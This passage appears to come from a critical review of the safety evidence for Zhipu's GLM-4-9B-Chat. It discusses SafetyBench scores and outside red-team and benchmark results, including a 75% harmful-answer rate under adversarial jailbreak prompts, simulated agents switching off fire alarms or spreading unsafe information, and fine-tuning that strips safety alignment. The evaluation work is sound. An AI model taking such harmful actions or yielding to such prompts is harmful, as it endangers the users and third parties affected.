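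The English figures are probably the real ones. The 69.0 on Zhipu AI's card matches the strict prompt-level score, and the card compares that figure with a score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a mainly English model. If so, the report has no valid Chinese IFEval result for GLM-4-9B-Chat, and the printed numbers make the model look nearly as good as GLM-4 (0520) at following Chinese instructions.

### What the report leaves out

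Zeng and colleagues don't say how many SFT examples or comparisons they used for GLM-4, or whether they trained GLM-4-9B-Chat with PPO, DPO or both. They name the five dimensions annotators scored but don't publish the guidelines, so it is unclear what counted as unsafe, or what annotators did when the most helpful answer was also the riskiest.

They also report no human ratings of GLM-4-9B-Chat's answers. *GLM-4.5* (2025), on a later Zhipu model, describes having people score the quality, but not the safety, of answers to 660 prompts, shown in random order. Of those prompts, 160 were in languages other than English and Chinese.

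The most important omission is a comparison of the same GLM-4 model with and without "safety alignment", which Zeng and colleagues list as a stage of post-training alongside SFT and RLHF. Outsiders can measure the combined effect of post-training by comparing the base and chat models, but they can't isolate the effect of the safety training or find out whether it made the model refuse more harmless requests.

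## What evidence is there that the released model is safe?

Most of the evidence comes from outside Zhipu's report. Zeng and colleagues give safety one short section, which lists several precautions and the results of a single safety test. Those results are for GLM-4 (0520), the larger model that Zhipu sells as a service, not GLM-4-9B-Chat. Other researchers later tested GLM-4-9B-Chat and found that it handles plainly harmful questions well, but does poorly when they come with a long document or when somebody deliberately tries to get around its training.

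### Zhipu's precautions

The team removed blacklisted web pages and text with sensitive keywords from the pre-training data. A keyword filter takes little compute, even on trillions of tokens, but it can discard a doctor's warning about an overdose and keep a guide to fraud that avoids the listed words. Zeng and colleagues don't publish the keywords, so readers can't tell how many concern danger and how many concern politics.

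During alignment, the team checked each training example for safety and removed the risky ones. Harmlessness was also a criterion for comparing the model's answers. A red team (a group that attacks a model to find its faults) keeps asking GLM-4 tricky questions that tend to cause unsafe answers. Annotators improve the harmful answers, and the team uses the improved versions for further training.

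The red team is the most promising of these measures because it deals with mistakes that GLM-4 actually makes. GLM-4-9B-Chat had the same post-training data, so it presumably learned from the corrections. But a smaller model will also make mistakes of its own, and Zeng and colleagues don't mention anyone looking for those.

The report gives no figures for any of these steps, including the share of data that the filters removed, the size of the red team, and how often GLM-4 gave harmful answers before and after the extra training. That last figure would have been the most useful, and the team had much of the data needed to calculate it, since they write that they collected all the harmful answers.

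### SafetyBench

The only safety scores in the report are from a multiple-choice test that Zhang, Lei and colleagues introduced in *SafetyBench* (2023). It has 11,435 questions in Chinese and English, which come from existing datasets, exams (many from Chinese middle schools) and ChatGPT, and people checked them. In one question, the model has to choose from four options the combination of actions that safely keeps food from drying out in the microwave. The actions include heating the food in the oven and covering it with a damp paper towel.

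Answering this question takes some knowledge of kitchens, but the model doesn't have to refuse a request or resist an attempt to make it do harm. Even a con artist could answer all the questions about fraud correctly. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) similarly object in *S-Eval* that multiple-choice safety tests don't match how people use these models and limit the risks that can show up in the answers.

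Zhang and colleagues anticipated the problem. They rewrote 70 difficult questions as ordinary requests and judged six models' replies by hand. The models that did better on the multiple-choice questions also replied safely more often, with a correlation of 0.91 for open-ended requests. But six models are very few, and the rewritten example is still an innocent question about a microwave, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a model treats someone who wants help with a crime. Scores on the two formats also differed a lot. The weakest model got only 22.9% of the multiple-choice questions right but replied safely to 75.7% of the open-ended requests.

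Zeng and colleagues used a Chinese subset of the test, which leaves out questions with highly sensitive keywords because Chinese companies' online services tend to block them. The subset has 2,100 questions, 300 in each category. The table shows their results, along with the score of Zhipu's ChatGLM2 service, which Zhang and colleagues had tested on the same subset in 2023.

| Category | ChatGLM2 (2023) | GLM-4 (0520) | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 (0613) | GPT-4 Turbo (Nov. 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) |
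|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and morality | 88.7 | 92.3 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 91.0 | 90.3 |
| Illegal activities | 92.3 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 93.3 | 92.0 | 91.3 |
| Mental health | 94.3 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 91.7 |
| Offensiveness | 83.7 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 87.7 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| Physical health | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Privacy and property | 89.7 | 88.6 | 88.7 | 91.3 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
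| Unfairness and bias | 66.3 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 73.3 | 74.3 | 75.0 |
| Overall | 86.8 | 87.2 | 87.5 | 89.7 | 88.1 | 87.9 |

Zeng and colleagues describe GLM-4's overall score as comparable with that of Claude 3 Opus and slightly behind the GPT-4 family, which is fair. But they identify physical health as the main weakness, which is hard to reconcile with their table. In that category, GLM-4 trails only the oldest of the three GPT-4 versions and is slightly ahead of the other two. The widest gap is in unfairness and bias, where it trails all three by 7 to 9 points. Random guessing would get about 50% in that category, so GLM-4's score of 66 is not very good.

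Even this weakness is hard to interpret. When Zhang and colleagues examined GPT-4's wrong answers on bias, they found that it sometimes failed to recognize a slang term or classified a neutral description of discrimination as biased. A low score may therefore mean that a model is bad at recognizing bias in a text, rather than that it treats people unfairly.

The ChatGLM2 column gives another reason to doubt the test. GLM-4 is two generations newer but scores only 0.4 points higher, a difference of about eight questions. Either Zhipu's models had hardly become safer, or SafetyBench can't detect the improvement. The second explanation seems more likely, because OpenAI's newer models also score no higher than its older one.

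Zhipu has kept using the test. Its August 2025 report on *GLM-4.5* gives that model an overall score of 89.87, close to 89.71 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 90.48 for Kimi K2. The questions are probably the same 2,100, since most category scores are exact multiples of 1/300. If so, GPT-4.1 did no better than GPT-4 did two years earlier. This time Zhipu names unfairness and bias as the area that needs work. It also credits GLM-4.5 with "preventing responses related to Illegal Activities", but a multiple-choice test can't establish that.

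As with AlignBench, some of the people who built SafetyBench also built the model. Going by their names, four of its ten authors belong to Team GLM: Lindong Wu, Xiao Liu, Jie Tang and the corresponding author, Minlie Huang. Zeng and colleagues list AlignBench, but not SafetyBench, among the tests they developed. There is no sign that the overlap affected the scores, and GLM-4 finished last of the five models in the report's table. Still, it would have been better to disclose the overlap.

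### Do GLM-4's results apply to the smaller model?

The shared post-training is a good reason to expect similar behavior, such as refusing an explicit request for help with a crime, but a weaker reason to expect a similar SafetyBench score, because that score depends heavily on knowledge.

Scores from Zhipu's earlier models suggest that larger models are safer. The ChatGLM2 service scored 86.8 on the Chinese subset, while the downloadable ChatGLM2-6B scored 73.0 on the full Chinese test. The questions differ, but GPT-4's scores on the two sets were within a point of each other, as were Baichuan2-13B-Chat's, so most of the 14-point gap is probably real. GLM-4-9B is far more capable than ChatGLM2-6B and may well be closer in safety to the larger GLM-4.

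Zhipu could easily have settled this, since running 2,100 multiple-choice questions on a nine-billion-parameter model takes little compute. Zeng and colleagues also include GLM-4-9B-Chat in six of their other tables.

### Tests of GLM-4-9B-Chat

The most favorable results come from researchers with no apparent tie to Zhipu. In *SafeDialBench* (2025), Cao, Jing and colleagues tested 19 models on 4,053 conversations in Chinese and English. In each conversation, the user tries to lead the model into unsafe answers over three to ten turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored each reply from 1 to 10 on whether the model recognized the risk, handled it safely and stayed consistent. The lowest-scoring turn set the score for the whole conversation.

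GLM-4-9B-Chat did best on ethics, which here means self-harm and abuse. Its scores of 7.50, 8.08 and 7.68 on the three abilities were the highest of the 18 models in the main table. It was weakest on aggression, such as threats and insults (6.84, 7.81 and 6.86). It averaged 7.62 across all six topics, almost level with the much larger Yi-34B-Chat (7.63) and ahead of ChatGPT-4o (7.33).

The average scores do not show that GLM-4-9B-Chat is safer than ChatGPT-4o, because they all lie between 7.2 and 7.7 and the ranking depends heavily on the choice of measure. Cao and colleagues also measured how often the user succeeded, counting any score below 7 as a success. On that measure ChatGPT-4o was the safest model and Baichuan2-7B-Chat was the worst, at 69.6%, even though Baichuan2-7B-Chat has a higher average score than ChatGPT-4o (7.44).

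The models replied to conversations prepared in advance, and Zhipu's own ChatGLM was one of three models used to generate the assistant's turns in them. This could have made the test harder or easier for GLM-4-9B-Chat. Still, the judge agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time on a sample of 100 conversations, and the result is decent evidence that the model is at least as safe as other open models of its time in this kind of conversation.

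GLM-4-9B-Chat was much less safe when given long documents. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 1,543 texts, averaging 5,424 words, on subjects such as fraud, self-harm and politics, each paired with a request that could lead to an unsafe answer. GLM-4-9B-Chat answered safely in 13.6% of cases, ranking 14th, compared with 55.6% without the document. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell even further, from 74.2% to 13.4%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku fell only from 89.9% to 77.7%.

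Part of this drop comes from the scoring. Lu and colleagues tested each long-document request twice, once before the text and once after it, and counted the case as safe only if both answers were safe. Without a document, one safe answer was enough. If the two answers were independent, a model that was safe 37% of the time in each position would be safe in both about 13.6% of the time. The true drop is therefore probably smaller than 42 points, but still large. The drop matters for this model because Zhipu advertises its ability to handle long texts, and reading a report or contract is an obvious use.

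Lu and colleagues also tested GLM-4-Plus, a larger Zhipu model, which did better than GLM-4-9B-Chat with documents (27.5%) and without them (62.0%). The study isn't independent of Zhipu, since its authors include two of the company's employees, two interns and its co-founder, Jie Tang. But they would have benefited from better scores for Zhipu's models, so their involvement makes these poor results more credible, if anything.

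Zhipu also promotes GLM-4-9B-Chat for its use of software tools, which let an unsafe model take harmful actions as well as write harmful text. *Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on 2,000 tasks, most of them in simulated settings such as an email account or a home alarm system. A model could fail by switching off every fire alarm on request, or by emailing "John" when the address book had several Johns. GLM-4-9B-Chat acted safely in 36.5% of cases and ranked ninth. Claude 3 Opus scored highest, at 59.8%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 19.9%.

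This is a good result for a small model. GLM-4-9B-Chat had the highest score of any model in cases where models tend to act before they have the necessary information (45.5%, against an average of 18.1%). That fits its strength on the Berkeley leaderboard at recognizing when no available function suits a request. Its worst category was spreading unsafe information through posts and emails, where it was safe only 6.0% of the time, the lowest score of any model. Two of the study's seven authors, Hongning Wang and Minlie Huang, belong to Team GLM.

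The model's clearest weakness is adversarial prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. *JailBench* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports harmful answers to 75.0% of these prompts, the second-worst result among 13 models, compared with 2.0% for plain harmful questions. Few ordinary users will write an adversarial prompt by accident, so the 2.0% rate is the better guide to what happens when one of them asks a harmful question, while the 75.0% rate better reflects what a determined person can get.

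Yuan and colleagues tested GLM-4-9B-Chat's predecessor, ChatGLM3-6B, but not GLM-4-9B-Chat itself. ChatGLM3-6B replied safely to 59.7% of risky prompts in Chinese and 57.7% in English, but only 29.2% in French. GLM-4-9B-Chat has had more multilingual training, so it may do better. But a developer who plans to use it in a language other than Chinese or English should test its safety in that language first.

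### What users can change

All these tests are of the model as Zhipu released it. Anyone who downloads the weights can train them further, which can weaken or remove the safety training, even by accident. For example, if a company fine-tunes the model on harmless customer emails, the model sees many examples of following instructions and none of refusing, which can make it refuse less often.

People can also break a model's safety alignment deliberately. For their safety research, Yuan and colleagues needed a model that would write dangerous test questions, so they fine-tuned Qwen-14B-Chat, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to break its safety alignment. The share of its questions that were usable in their test rose from 19.0% to 82.8%. Somebody with worse intentions could do the same to GLM-4-9B-Chat. The license bans illegal uses but doesn't make this fine-tuning technically harder.

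Downloaded models also lack the external safeguards that online services can have. Yuan and colleagues attribute the high safety scores of Baidu's ErnieBot partly to a separate system that checks content and filters out sensitive words. A company that runs GLM-4-9B-Chat on its own computers has to add such a system itself, and the model cards contain no instruction to do so.

A safety score for open weights describes only the model as released, so a developer who builds on it has to test the version that people will actually use. This does not make the release reckless, because a model of this size was not much help to criminals even in 2024, and similar models were already available.

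### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, two weeks before the release, Zhipu was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to assess the severe risks of their frontier models, to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

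The commitments apply to general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. GLM-4-9B-Chat was well below that level, scoring 28.8 on GPQA compared with 49.3 for GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu therefore didn't break the commitments by releasing the model without a framework or a risk assessment. GLM-4 (0520) is a closer case, since Zeng and colleagues say it rivals or outperforms GPT-4 on general tests.

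Zhipu's signature on the international commitments is not evidence that GLM-4-9B-Chat is safe, because the commitments are about severe risks from the most powerful systems. Researchers found more ordinary problems in this model, such as passing on false information or giving bad advice about a document. Zhipu could have tested for these without any international agreement.
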